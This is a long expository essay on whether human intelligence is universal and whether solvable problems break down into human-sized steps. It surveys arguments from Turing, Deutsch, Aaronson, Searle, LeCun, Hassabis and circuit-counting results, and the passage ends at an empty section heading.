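# Whether solvable problems break down into human-sized steps, and whether human intelligence is a universal measure of difficulty

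## What is being claimed

Philosophers, computer scientists and AI researchers disagree about whether human intelligence is universal, meaning that people with enough time and paper could solve every problem that any mind could solve. Some hold that any solvable problem breaks down into steps a person can follow, so other minds (larger brains, machines, any aliens) could outdo humans only in speed and memory. Others hold that human ways of thinking are a small sample of the possible ones, and that a problem can be very hard for people and easy for something else, or the reverse. The answer affects how far people could follow and check the work of a more capable mind, and whether human effort is a sensible unit for measuring what machines can do.

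Much of the dispute starts from a comparison with chimpanzees. Human civilisation flies aircraft, launches rockets and talks across oceans, and chimpanzees will never do any of this unless they evolve into something else. If a superior mind were as far above humans, it could do useful things that human civilisation could not manage within the lifetime of the universe. Building a human-level AI to do the job doesn't count. The examples that come to mind are mostly things humans already do, only faster or on a larger scale.

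Some people conclude from this that a threshold separates chimpanzees from humans and that there is no comparable threshold above humans. They borrow the idea from computer science. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer, can do things that a device with a small fixed memory cannot do, however fast it runs. General-purpose computers differ from one another only in efficiency. A superintelligent machine might have a vast working memory, run a million trains of thought at once, and finish in a year what would take mathematicians centuries, but on this view it would still be solving the same problems.

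There are good reasons for doubt. Shortly before humans appeared, a chimpanzee could have compared itself with an ant and concluded, by the same reasoning, that there was no higher level left to reach. If there are problems beyond human reach, they are probably among the ones humans find hardest to think of, so failing to name one is weak evidence that none exist. Defenders reply that human language can describe any problem, and that a description too long to hold in one's head can be stored in a file. But nobody has shown that any language can express everything, and a speaker who lacked a concept would not notice that the word for it was missing. Being able to state a problem also doesn't mean being able to solve it, as the open questions in physics show.

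Most people never learn quantum physics, which raises the question of where the threshold for universality sits. If universality is all-or-nothing, there should be a level of ability below which a person lacks it and above which more ability only saves time, but no particular level looks plausible. If it comes in degrees, a mind might have more of it than the cleverest human. Defenders answer that we can learn little about the design of the human brain from one person's failure, just as we can learn little about computers from a broken laptop. They also say that most adults could master a hard theorem with a lifetime and a patient tutor, though nobody has tested whether this is true.

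The evolutionary record is ambiguous too. On an evolutionary timescale, humans built civilisations almost as soon as they became able to. This fits the idea that humans have only just crossed a threshold. But it also suggests that humans are close to the least intelligent creatures that could build a civilisation, and that gives no reason to think they are near the upper limit of intelligence.

### Problems, algorithms and Turing machines

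In computer science, a problem is a family of questions with a rule for what counts as a right answer. "Multiply two whole numbers" is a problem, and 317 × 913 is one instance of it. Any single instance can be solved by a method that just writes down its answer, so computer scientists ask whether one method works for every instance.

*The Church-Turing Thesis* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1997) sets four conditions for a method to count as an algorithm. The method must consist of a finite number of exact instructions and, if followed without error, produce the result in a finite number of steps. A human being must be able to carry it out, at least in principle, with only paper and pencil, and it must demand "no insight, intuition, or ingenuity" from that person.

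The Turing machine began as a description of a person doing calculations. In the 1930s a "computer" was someone who did sums for a living, and Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, imagined one working on paper ruled into squares "like a child's arithmetic book". This clerk can take in only a limited number of symbols at a glance, just as people have to count a row of nines to tell whether it has fifteen digits or sixteen. The clerk also has a finite number of states of mind and changes at most one symbol at a time. Turing's machine replaces the clerk with a device that reads and writes symbols on a strip of squares, following a table of rules for what to do next.

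Turing also described a universal machine, which can imitate any other Turing machine by reading that machine's rules from its own strip. The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can do whatever any algorithm can do. It is easy to show the converse, that a person can work through any Turing machine's program by rote. Much of the support for the belief that humans are universal comes from this converse.

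### Three claims that are easy to run together

People who say that human intelligence is universal may mean any of the following.

- The universality claim: humans, with enough time and external memory, can carry out or understand any reasoning that any mind can. The physicist David Deutsch is its best-known defender.
- The decomposition claim: most feasibly solvable problems have a human-comprehensible decomposition. A problem is feasibly solvable if some physically possible system could solve it with realistic time, memory and energy. To decompose it is to solve smaller problems and combine their answers. The decomposition is human-comprehensible if one person can understand and do each step in a short time with pen and paper, if the intermediate results mean something to people, and if the total length is feasible.
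- The yardstick claim: how difficult a problem is for humans is a good guide to how difficult it is for any mind.

*On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2021) gives 317 × 913 as an example of a task that most people fail. Most people do fail it in their heads, but a schoolchild can do it on paper. The child starts with 3 × 7 = 21, writes 1 and carries 2, and after two more products has 317 × 3 = 951. The 1 in the tens column gives 3,170, and the 9 in the hundreds column gives 285,300. The three rows add up to 289,421. The calculation takes nine single-digit products and some carrying, and the child never needs to hold more than a few digits in mind.

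This supports the universality claim, at least the part about carrying out steps, since paper supplies the memory that the head lacks. It is also an example of decomposition, because the steps are tiny, the work takes a few minutes, and each partial result has a meaning (951 is three 317s). But one example is poor evidence about most problems, especially when it comes from arithmetic, where people spent centuries developing a notation that makes such steps easy. It also doesn't test the yardstick claim, because the working on paper shows only how much effort the calculation takes a person, not how much it would take anything else.

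The universality claim can be true even if the decomposition claim is false. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large table of numbers that it acquires in training. A person could run one by hand, because each step is a multiplication or an addition of the kind just described. If one answer takes a billion such steps, a clerk who did one a minute without stopping would need about 1,900 years and would write down a billion intermediate numbers that mean nothing to anybody. The steps are human-sized, but the other two conditions fail. On a stronger reading of universality, people could eventually understand the whole calculation, but it would still take just as many steps.

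In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, the physicist and software designer Stephen Wolfram thinks that all computing systems above a low threshold are equally sophisticated, so a bigger brain would be no more capable of computation in general. But he also thinks that for much of the world, the only general way to learn what a system will do is to run its rules step by step. In his view, brains cope by finding "pockets" where a shortcut exists, and human concepts are labels for some of these pockets. A bigger brain might keep many more of them in mind. Human languages have perhaps 30,000 common words, while present neural networks, by Wolfram's account, can contain millions of internal concepts, most of which have no word. He leaves open whether those concepts are useful outside the network. He suspects that people could still say something meaningful about what a bigger brain was doing, which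 is a weaker claim than that they could follow every step.

The decomposition claim does not entail the yardstick claim. Suppose every feasibly solvable problem had a human-comprehensible decomposition. One problem might take a person a hundred steps and another ten thousand, so people would call the second much harder. A different mind might solve the second immediately but still need the same hundred steps for the first. It would rank the two in the opposite order, and neither ranking would be a mistake. The number of steps also doesn't measure how hard it is to find them. Children learn long multiplication from a teacher in weeks, but somebody had to invent it, and a problem can have a short decomposition that people take a thousand years to discover. The yardstick claim does not entail the decomposition claim either. All minds might find the same problems hard, and solve some of them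 by a kind of judgement that none could explain in steps.

### The opposing view

The contrary position is that humans are unusually flexible specialists. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, a page in the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that generality is real but comes in degrees, and that humans have far more of it than mice do. Humans fly faster than falcons and dive deeper than sperm whales in machines they designed, although nothing in their ancestors' lives prepared them for either. The chess program Deep Blue could only play chess, while the methods behind the Go program AlphaGo also learned chess and Atari games. Humans cannot learn to play chess as well as the best programs, at least within the time limits of a game. The page acknowledges that nobody has a mature formal theory of generality. Its chess example also assumes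 an unaided player with limited time, so it counts more against the yardstick claim than against universality.

Some philosophers go further and argue that the human mind cannot grasp certain truths. *The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) critically reviews these "new mysterians". Noam Chomsky regards the existence of human cognitive limits as a truism of biology. Steven Pinker adds that natural selection would not have produced a brain able to understand the universe when one that used fewer resources could raise children. Jerry Fodor argues that any finite mind has some built-in structure that restricts the thoughts it can have, so a superior intelligence would also have blind spots, perhaps in other places.

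Colin McGinn's version bears most directly on decomposition. He conjectures that humans understand things only by analysing them into basic elements and the laws by which these combine. He argues that some problems cannot be solved this way, and his main example is how the brain produces consciousness. He adds that such problems need not be harder in themselves than the ones science has solved, but that human minds are not suited to them. If McGinn is right, the decomposition claim and the yardstick claim both have exceptions, and for the same reason.

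Boudry and colleagues reply that McGinn's evidence is mostly bewilderment, which proves little. Physicists find quantum mechanics bewildering and still use it to predict experiments very accurately. They want the mysterians to show, for each alleged mystery, that no possible combination of instruments, notation, computers and other people would bring humans any closer to a solution. That is a fair demand to make of someone who says humans will never solve a problem. It gives much less support to the decomposition claim, because they count computers among the aids and allow that science might slow down under ever-rising costs without reaching a hard limit.

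### Who solves it, how, and by when

Much of the disagreement comes from people answering different questions. For example, some take "humans" to mean a single person, and others a civilisation. Probably no single scientist understands every detail behind the discovery of the Higgs boson, but Boudry and colleagues argue that the scientific community does. Counting the community tends to mean counting its tools too, which risks making the universality claim empty. If people may use any machine they can build, then humans have solved whatever an AI solves. Excluding human-level AI, as the chimpanzee comparison does, only partly avoids this problem. A Go program has far less general ability than a human, yet sometimes the only reason anyone can give for preferring one move to another is that the program rates it higher.

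Carrying out steps is also different from understanding them. Turing imagined a clerk who does one step at a sitting, writes a note on how to continue, then goes away and forgets all about it. The calculation still comes out right, and the clerk never needs to know what it is for. There are also grades of understanding. Mathematicians can prove that a tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube, has 16 corners and 32 edges, but probably none of them can picture one. Boudry and colleagues call the first kind of understanding representational and the second imaginative, and criticize the mysterians for conflating them.

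Finding a solution can also take much more work than checking one. The obvious way to find two three-digit numbers that multiply to 289,421 is to try dividing by the primes in order. That means testing twenty-three primes, from 2 to 83, to find the factors 11, 83 and 317. Checking the answer, 317 and 913, takes one multiplication. People may be able to check many solutions they would never have found, which would help anyone supervising a more capable mind but would do little to support the claim that human intelligence is a universal measure of difficulty.

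Time matters as much. A truth table tests whether a logical formula holds in every case by listing all the combinations of true and false for its variables. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses it as an example of a method that a person could apply to any formula in principle but to hardly any in practice. With thirty variables, the table has a little over a billion (2³⁰) rows, which would take some 2,000 years to fill in at one row a minute. People who agree on all these facts may still disagree about whether humans "can" do this, because some mean in principle and others mean in practice.

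Finally, the answer depends on which problems are included. Some have no algorithm. Church and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary formula of standard (first-order) logic is provable. That limit applies to every mind that works by algorithm, so it does not distinguish humans from other such minds, and the decomposition claim excludes these problems because it covers only feasibly solvable ones. Defenders of universality sometimes narrow the range further, to problems worth solving. They concede that bats navigate by echo far better than people do, but argue that people have no need to. However, humans decide which problems are worth solving, and they choose only from those they have thought of.

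## The argument that any reasoner can follow any reasoning

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who studies how hard problems are for computers, made a well-known case for universality in *The Singularity Is Far*. He was replying to Ray Kurzweil, who had predicted that people would upload their brains by about 2045. Aaronson grants that this may happen some day, but he doubts that future machine minds would be as incomprehensible to people as people are to dogs. He reasons that all computers above a certain threshold can simulate one another. In his view, a person who thought ten thousand times faster than everyone else would be impressive, but others could still understand events by playing them in "extreme slow motion". At that ratio, one day of the fast thinker's work would take anyone else about 27 years.

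The novelist Greg Egan made a similar comparison in *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009), a conversation with the philosopher Russell Blackford. Egan says his 1988 home computer could do anything his 2008 one could, except respond to outside events in real time, if he had the patience to swap floppy disks all day. He suspects that minds are broadly similar. Billion-year-old aliens would know a lot that humans don't, but "given enough patience, and a very large notebook" humans could come to understand it.

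David Deutsch takes the idea furthest by calling humans universal explainers, meaning that they can explain anything that has an explanation. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion, quotes passages from his book *The Beginning of Infinity* in which he answers the astrophysicist Martin Rees. Rees had speculated that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch sees two possibilities. If human brains lack only speed or memory, computers can supply them, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If brains lack something else, part of the world has no explanation that people could ever reach, which Deutsch considers no better than an appeal to the supernatural.

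Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, adds an argument from the philosopher Karl Popper that all thinkers create explanations in fundamentally the same way, by guessing and criticising their guesses. He concludes that human brains can think anything an artificial mind can, within limits of speed and memory that technology can equalise. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has also cited Turing machines to support a related view.

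The argument that these writers share runs roughly as follows.

1. All thinking, in any mind, is computation.
2. A machine with a small set of basic operations can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory.
3. A person with pencil and paper can carry out those basic operations.
4. So a person with enough time and paper can simulate the reasoning of any mind, one step after another.
5. Anyone who can simulate a piece of reasoning can understand it.
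6. So a person with enough time and paper can understand the reasoning of any mind.

The first four steps form a coherent argument. Step 1 is a philosophical assumption, but many people on both sides accept it, and steps 2 and 3 come from Turing's work. Step 5 goes from "can simulate" to "can understand", and nothing in the theory of computation supports that inference. Aaronson makes it within a few sentences, and Egan introduces it with the words "I suspect". Deutsch relies on it less, because he has a separate argument about explanations.

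### Following rules without understanding them

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a set of rules for handling Chinese symbols. The man receives messages, follows the rules, and sends out symbols that pass for a Chinese speaker's replies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* quotes Searle's conclusion that no computer understands Chinese just by running the right program, because a computer has nothing that the man lacks.

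Some of Searle's critics answered that the man is only part of a system, and that the system as a whole understands Chinese. Searle asked them to suppose that the man memorises all the rules and works in his head. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, he reasoned that the whole system is now inside the man, who still understands no Chinese, so the system doesn't either.

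Philosophers still disagree about who won, but this hardly matters for step 5, because both sides agree that the man doesn't understand Chinese. People who think that all thinking is computation have good reason to side with the critics, but then they have to say that the system understands while the person operating it does not. Searle avoids this by rejecting step 1. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern Branwen similarly argues that an ant with galaxies of notebooks and billions of years could perhaps understand human civilisation, but the understanding would be in the notebooks, and it is unclear how the ant would make good use of them.

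The best reply is that people can do more than follow rules as the man in the room does. They can look back over what they have written, notice a recurring pattern, and give it a name. A man who studied Searle's rules instead of just obeying them might work out a good deal of Chinese grammar. People can also understand a result without going through every step. Anyone can see, without writing the number out, that a billion tens multiplied together give a number ending in zero.

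This is a reasonable reply, but it requires dropping step 5. Understanding now depends on finding the patterns, and Turing's results don't guarantee that there are any, or that a person would spot them. Deutsch himself thinks that the only way to find out what an artificial mind will never think is to run it. So people could have a complete copy of its program and still not know where its reasoning would lead.

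A commenter on *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* says that as a small child they could have learned to manipulate the symbols of simple logic, and that those operations are enough to build any calculation in semiconductor physics. But they would have had no idea what the calculation was for, and if they had forgotten a piece of it, they could not have worked it out again. They understand the physics now, after years of learning other things first.

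### Concepts that a mind might lack

McGinn, one of the mysterians, calls a kind of mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property or theory. Rats, for example, may be closed to something that monkeys can grasp. Chomsky similarly separates problems, which people have some idea how to approach, from mysteries, which the human mind may be unable to understand. He compares humans with a rat in a maze where the way out is to turn right at every prime-numbered fork. Rats can learn many mazes, but practice won't help with this one if they can't form the idea of a prime number.

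In the interview *David Deutsch*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel asked the physicist whether he had a strong reason to rule out problems of this kind. Deutsch said that no experiment could settle the question, but he thinks that anyone who calls something impossible owes an explanation of why. Mathematicians, for example, have proved that no method can settle every mathematical question. The argument that humans must have blind spots because it would be arrogant to think otherwise is much weaker. Deutsch added that even if the laws of physics contained a function that nobody could compute, physicists could write it as *f*(*x*) and study its properties.

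His charge of supernaturalism is less convincing. Chimpanzees can't understand quantum theory, but that doesn't make it supernatural. Deutsch would answer that chimpanzees can't explain anything, whereas humans gained the whole ability in one jump. But in *The Beginning of Infinity* he allows that there could be other levels of universality. He tentatively assumes there aren't, because he knows of no plausible argument for them.

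Rees's aliens might also have brains with special equipment for concepts that humans lack. Deutsch told Patel that any such equipment must be a kind of computer, so an artificial part that sent the same signals would give a human the same ability. He may be right, but a person who needs a new brain part to understand something can't understand it with only patience and a large notebook.

A reader of Egan's interview brought up the philosopher Donald Davidson, who argued against the idea that two minds could think so differently that nobody could translate between them. The reader concluded that if aliens think at all, people could translate what they say, given enough time. This is less persuasive because speech is not the only sign of thought. People might recognise that aliens think from the machines they built, but still be unable to follow the plans for those machines.

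### Expressive power and limited resources

A more careful answer to closure comes from a dispute about learning. Fodor argued that nobody can learn a truly new basic concept. He thought people learn a concept by testing a guess about what it means, and they can't make the guess unless they already have the concept. If so, learning can never increase a mind's expressive power, the range of thoughts it can form.

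In *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, Rule and Piantadosi (2025) reply that humans cannot gain expressive power because the human mind, like a universal Turing machine, can already express every possible computation. If concepts are computations, then every concept that any mind could have is equivalent to some combination of operations that humans already have.

They give two main reasons to think the mind is universal in this sense. The first is that Turing modelled his machine on a person calculating. The second is that many people learn to use universal systems, such as programming languages, and some universal systems are very simple (there are universal Turing machines with fewer than two dozen rules). They add that people could not reason about such systems without being universal themselves. This goes too far, because logicians also prove theorems about imaginary machines that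 answer questions no Turing machine can, and nobody concludes that logicians are such machines.

If Rule and Piantadosi are right, anyone who believes in closure must hold either that some concepts are not computations or that the human mind is not universal. But their argument is about minds with unlimited memory and time. They insist that real people have strict limits on both, and those limits put some thoughts out of reach.

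Suppose a mind can combine at most five symbols at once. It cannot form a thought that needs six, even if it has all six. But it can combine three of them and name the result, do the same with the other three, and then combine the two names. Psychologists call this chunking. The mind now has a thought it could not form before, and Rule and Piantadosi count this as real learning.

Chunking is probably the most promising way to get from simulating to understanding, since it builds up ideas that a person can use, but it can be slow. If a concept has a million basic parts and no combination of them repeats, a mind limited to five symbols at a time needs about 250,000 chunks, which would take 68 years to learn at ten a day. A mind with room for fifty symbols would need about 20,000 chunks, which would take less than six years at the same rate. Repeated patterns would shorten the work for both,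 but a difference in working memory alone can determine what someone can learn in a lifetime. One of Egan's readers similarly objected that to grasp a complicated relationship, a person has to keep enough of its parts in mind at once.

Other critics go further and say that no real mind is universal, because a universal Turing machine has unlimited memory and nothing real does. In the discussion of Deutsch's book, a defender replied that people can make more memory whenever they need it. That is a fair answer about storage, since a person who runs out of paper can buy more, and programmers call laptops universal even though their memory is finite. But people can't yet increase their working memory or lifespan as needed, so the reply is a poor answer about those limits.

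### Differences between people

Patel's main challenge to Deutsch was that people differ too much for all of them to be universal explainers. By his account, 21 to 24 per cent of Americans in a national literacy survey scored at the lowest level, where people can't find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip. He asked whether these people could explain or invent quantum computing. If not, he said, the theory fails.

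Deutsch answered that a hardware problem such as brain damage can put a task out of someone's reach, but that something affecting a quarter of the population must be a matter of software, by which he means knowledge, interests and culture. Brett Hall, who writes about Deutsch's ideas, would like to speak Mandarin but will never want to badly enough to learn it. Some of Deutsch's relatives, though, had to move to a foreign country and soon spoke languages they had never wanted to learn. In his 2019 essay, Deutsch adds that prehistoric people had capable brains but went hundreds of thousands of years with almost no innovation, which he blames on cultures that crushed new ideas in childhood.

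Patel then pointed to identical twins who grew up in different adoptive families. Their IQ scores correlate at about 0.8, he said, roughly what one would expect if the same person took the test on two different days. Deutsch suggested that twins might share some unidentified trait that affects how parents treat them at, say, age four. Patel found it odd that unrelated families would all respond to a trait that researchers had failed to find. Deutsch replied that parents unconsciously notice a great deal about their children. This is possible, but he offered no evidence for it, and one could explain away almost any finding about inheritance the same way.

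A better defence is that universality doesn't require people to be equal. Hall argues that it does imply everyone has the same capacity to learn, according to *Episode 53*, a podcast on universality and IQ. But Egan's two computers were both universal, and one was far faster. Programs running on identical hardware can also differ greatly. A reader of the interview mentioned two such chess programs about 400 rating points apart, a gap at which the stronger one should score about 91 per cent of the points. So people could all be universal and still differ enormously in what they manage to learn in seventy years. This defence rescues the claim in principle, but we can then infer very little from it about what any particular person will ever understand.

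Deutsch also made a remark to Patel that weakens his own side's case. He guesses that an ape's brain could run a human mind if somebody changed it neuron by neuron, but actual apes can't learn quantum theory. So the fact that a brain could run some program tells us little about what the mind now using that brain can learn, and this must be as true of humans as of apes.

### When speed decides what gets solved

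If a process performs 10¹⁵ basic operations a second, a person doing one operation a second without sleeping would need about 32 million years to work through one second of it. Writing out those operations at fifty to a sheet would produce a stack of paper two million kilometres high, about five times the distance to the Moon. Eight billion people could finish the work in a day and a half, but only if it split perfectly into independent pieces and nobody slept. Experiments in dividing work among many people have used far smaller tasks.

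Defenders can fairly reply that the one method that is sure to work takes this much effort, but that much shorter methods may exist. People can understand how a computer adds two numbers without following every transistor. Similarly, a short explanation might cover most of what the process did in that second. But being able to simulate a process doesn't show whether such explanations usually exist.

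Deutsch's reply, as he told Patel, is that if somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use it to make their own thinking just as fast. Patel doubted that anyone could expand human brains so easily. Running the process on a computer would save the 32 million years, but the person would be reading its output, much like someone outside Searle's room. To think the steps through at that speed, people would have to speed up their brains, which nobody knows how to do.

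Aaronson himself has argued that resources matter in questions like these. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) discusses a table that lists a reply to every possible conversation up to some maximum length. The table is finite, so in principle a machine could hold a convincing conversation by looking up each reply. But the table's size grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. With an alphabet of thirty symbols, there are about 10¹⁴⁷⁷ possible conversations of a thousand characters, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. With unlimited time and paper, even this table could match any mind in conversation, but few people would say that it understands anything. So being able to do something with unlimited resources can't be enough for understanding.

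*Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) applies the same reasoning to Searle's Chinese room. If the man's rules are a table of this kind, he could never search it fast enough to fool the people outside. A compact program would avoid this objection, but a man running it by hand could still take millions of years to give his first reply.

On some problems, though, even a huge advantage in speed helps little. The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, and the number of possible routes grows very quickly as cities are added. A person who checked one route a second could try every route through ten cities in about two days. A machine 10¹⁵ times faster could manage only twenty-two cities in the same time. Deutsch concedes that there are many such problems that people could not solve in the age of the universe, and a faster mind that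 tried every route would soon get stuck too.

Some writers conclude that superhuman minds would have only a small advantage over people, since the work needed to solve problems would rise just as steeply for them. Gwern wrote his essay in reply to this argument, and he points out that better methods can avoid much of that work. Researchers have solved a travelling salesman problem with 85,900 cities exactly, and by 2007 they had found a route through 1.9 million cities that was within 0.05 per cent of the best possible length.

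Gwern also argues that a small advantage can still decide the outcome, because the winner of a competition often takes most of the prize. A horse can win a race by a fraction of a second. In 2016 the best chess program was rated about 3358, and the world champion Magnus Carlsen's highest rating was about 2882. Gwern calculates from these ratings that the program would win about 94 per cent of single games and 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. Carlsen might understand every one of the program's moves if he had a year to study each, but he would still lose the match.

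## How small a share of possible functions human minds can compute

Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks human intelligence is nowhere near general, because a brain can compute only a tiny share of all possible functions. The count behind his argument is right, with one correction, but it applies to every mind that could fit inside the universe, so it is little help in comparing humans with other minds.

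### Counting Boolean functions

A Boolean function assigns 0 or 1 to every string of *n* bits, where each bit is 0 or 1. "Are both bits 1?" is a Boolean function of two bits. Two bits can form four strings (00, 01, 10 and 11), and a function gives one of two answers for each, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible functions. Jukna (2012), in *Boolean Function Complexity*, gives the general total as 2^(2ⁿ), so each extra bit squares the number of functions.

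| Bits | Possible strings | Boolean functions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 32 | 4,294,967,296 |
| 6 | 64 | about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| 1,000,000 | about 10^301,030 | about 2^(10^301,030) |

Many ordinary tasks have this form. Deciding whether a black-and-white picture shows a cat is a Boolean function with one bit for each pixel.

In a 2019 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman (AI Podcast, *Yann LeCun*), LeCun notes that about a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. If each fibre is either on or off, the brain receives a million bits, and recognising a pattern in them means computing a Boolean function of a million bits. He concludes that the visual cortex can compute only a tiny fraction of these functions and that humans are "ridiculously specialized".

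There are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible functions. The transcript gives the number as two to the one million, which is the number of possible inputs. Suppose a brain has 10¹⁴ connections between its neurons, and that 32 bits are enough to describe each one. The brain then stores at most 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits. Those bits have 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) possible arrangements, and each arrangement computes at most one function. The number of functions is vastly larger, so such a brain can compute only a tiny share of them, as LeCun argues. His argument would fail if there were only 2^1,000,000 functions, because the brain would have more than enough arrangements for all of them.

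The brain runs out of storage long before the input reaches a million bits. It could store a complete list of answers for all strings of 51 bits, but not for all strings of 52. A grid of eight by eight black or white squares has 64 bits and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible patterns. A typical function of those patterns has no description much shorter than the full list of answers, which would need nearly 6,000 times the brain's storage.

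LeCun also gave Fridman a thought experiment in which someone cuts a baby's optic nerve and inserts a device that shuffles the signals from its million fibres, always in the same way. Every signal still reaches the visual cortex, but signals from neighbouring points in a scene now arrive far apart, and neurons there connect mainly with others close by. LeCun is certain that the child would never learn to see as well as other people. He cited no experiment, so this is a plausible guess.

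If he is right, a computer could solve a problem that the visual cortex cannot. Neighbouring points in a scene usually have similar brightness, so a program could compare the fibres' signals over many images, work out which fibres belong side by side, and undo the shuffle. A person could make the same comparisons on paper, but a million fibres form about 500 billion pairs, and checking one pair a minute would take almost a million years. This is better evidence than the count because it concerns a problem that a computer could solve.

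Fridman replied that the brain still seems impressively adaptable. LeCun answered that people feel general only because they can't imagine the tasks that are beyond them. He compared this with a container of gas, which people describe with a few numbers such as pressure and temperature. They treat everything they don't know about the molecules as heat, but LeCun thinks the molecules could be moving in highly structured ways that humans are not wired to notice. He may be right, but other minds would also struggle to keep track of the molecules. A litre of air contains roughly 2.5 × 10²² of them, and storing even one bit about each would fill about eight million brains.

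### The exchange with Demis Hassabis

LeCun has repeated his conclusion many times since. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes a talk in Paris in which he said he dislikes the term "artificial general intelligence" because human intelligence is quite specialised. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that he said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence, and that in December 2025 Hassabis responded on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect".

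Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the kinds of problem it learns. But he said that a general system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described human brains and large AI models as approximate Turing machines.

In February 2026, LeCun and three colleagues published a reply, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), in which they deny confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined universal intelligence in 2007 as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, including every computable one. Hassabis seems to use "general intelligence" to mean the ability to adapt to any computable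 task, given enough time and resources. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that humans have neither ability. They doubt that the brain is approximately a Turing machine, but say that even if it were, people could handle only a small fraction of possible problems because their time, memory and attention are finite.

Much of this depends on whether we mean what people can do in principle, as Hassabis does, or in practice, as LeCun does. But most functions of a million bits would require more memory than the universe could supply. The only way to specify such a function is to list practically all of its answers, and the list would have about 10^301,030 entries, vastly more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. It is hard to see why anyone would want to compute one, though.

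Goldfeder and colleagues also reject Legg and Hutter's definition because no finite system could perform well in every computable environment. That is true, but the definition doesn't require a system to do so. Legg and Hutter take a weighted average in which an environment counts for half as much with every bit added to the shortest program that describes it. Almost all environments therefore have almost no effect on the score, and an agent can score well without mastering them.

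LeCun said on the podcast that people "suck" at chess because they lack the speed and memory to explore the tree of possible moves. Goldfeder and colleagues add that Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, since it is now fairly easy to write a program that plays much better. Hassabis answered that Carlsen has limited memory and limited time to choose a move. He finds it amazing that humans, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, invented chess, science and the Boeing 747.

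People can invent a game in an afternoon and still not know the best way to play it centuries later, so inventing a game doesn't show that they can play it well. The Boeing 747 is better evidence of human ability, because a 747 has to fly, and designing one means solving many problems that no hunter-gatherer faced. It shows that human abilities extend far beyond what evolution selected them for, though not that they extend to everything.

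LeCun's example, like the earlier comparisons with chess programs, counts more against the yardstick claim than against universality, since he attributes the machines' wins to speed and memory. Goldfeder and colleagues also lack an absolute scale for judging Carlsen. They compare him with programs instead of people, and computers have worked out perfect play only for positions with a few pieces left on the board.

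### Functions that no physical mind can compute

LeCun's count would distinguish humans from other minds if those minds could compute many more of these functions. The main reason to doubt that they could comes from *The Synthesis of Two Terminal Switching Circuits* (1949), by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Shannon studied networks of electrical switches, but the same reasoning applies to circuits, which are networks of gates. A gate is a simple component that turns one or two bits into one bit, for example by producing a 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. For inputs of a fixed length, a circuit can compute anything a computer program can.

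Rao (2021), in *Tight Bounds for Circuits and Counting Arguments*, gives a short proof that some functions need enormous circuits.

1. To describe a circuit with *s* gates, go through the gates one at a time. Each performs one of three operations and takes each of its two inputs from one of at most *s* places, which gives at most 3*s*² options. Allowing for the gates that only read the input, 4*s*² is a safe upper limit.
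2. There are therefore at most (4*s*²)ˢ circuits of this size.
3. If *s* is 2ⁿ/3*n* and *n* is large enough, this number is smaller than 2^(2ⁿ), the number of functions. Each circuit computes only one function, so there are not enough circuits to go round.

Rao calculates that slightly smaller circuits, with 2ⁿ/4*n* gates, can compute at most one function in 2^(2ⁿ⁻²). With ten input bits, for example, circuits of 25 gates can compute no more than one function in 10⁷⁷. The mathematician Oleg Lupanov proved that roughly 2ⁿ/*n* gates are enough for any function (Beame and Sabharwal, 2004, *Circuit Complexity and the Polytime Hierarchy*), so almost every function is about as hard to compute as a function can be.

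With a million input bits, almost every function needs more than 10^301,023 gates, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Even with 276 input bits, fewer than it takes to describe a 17-by-17 grid of black or white squares, almost every function needs more gates than there are atoms. Nearly all the functions that LeCun says a human brain can't compute therefore can't be computed by anything else either.

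Shannon's method proves that hard functions are very common, but it doesn't identify any. Suppose you have a list of who knows whom in a large group and want to know whether it includes fifty people who all know one another. Problems of this kind look very hard, but mathematicians have not proved that the circuits for them must become impractically large as the group and the number of mutual acquaintances sought grow. Jukna explains that a small circuit might use "deep, devious, and fiendishly clever ideas", and it is extremely difficult to prove that no such idea exists.

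The functions that people can describe in words are very unusual. There are about 10²⁴⁶⁶ Boolean functions of just thirteen bits, but only about 10¹⁴⁷⁷ thousand-character conversations in the lookup table that Aaronson discussed, so almost none of those functions can be described in a thousand characters. Any problem that someone can state therefore belongs to a tiny minority, and we can't assume that it is as hard as a typical function.

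### Comparing one mind with another

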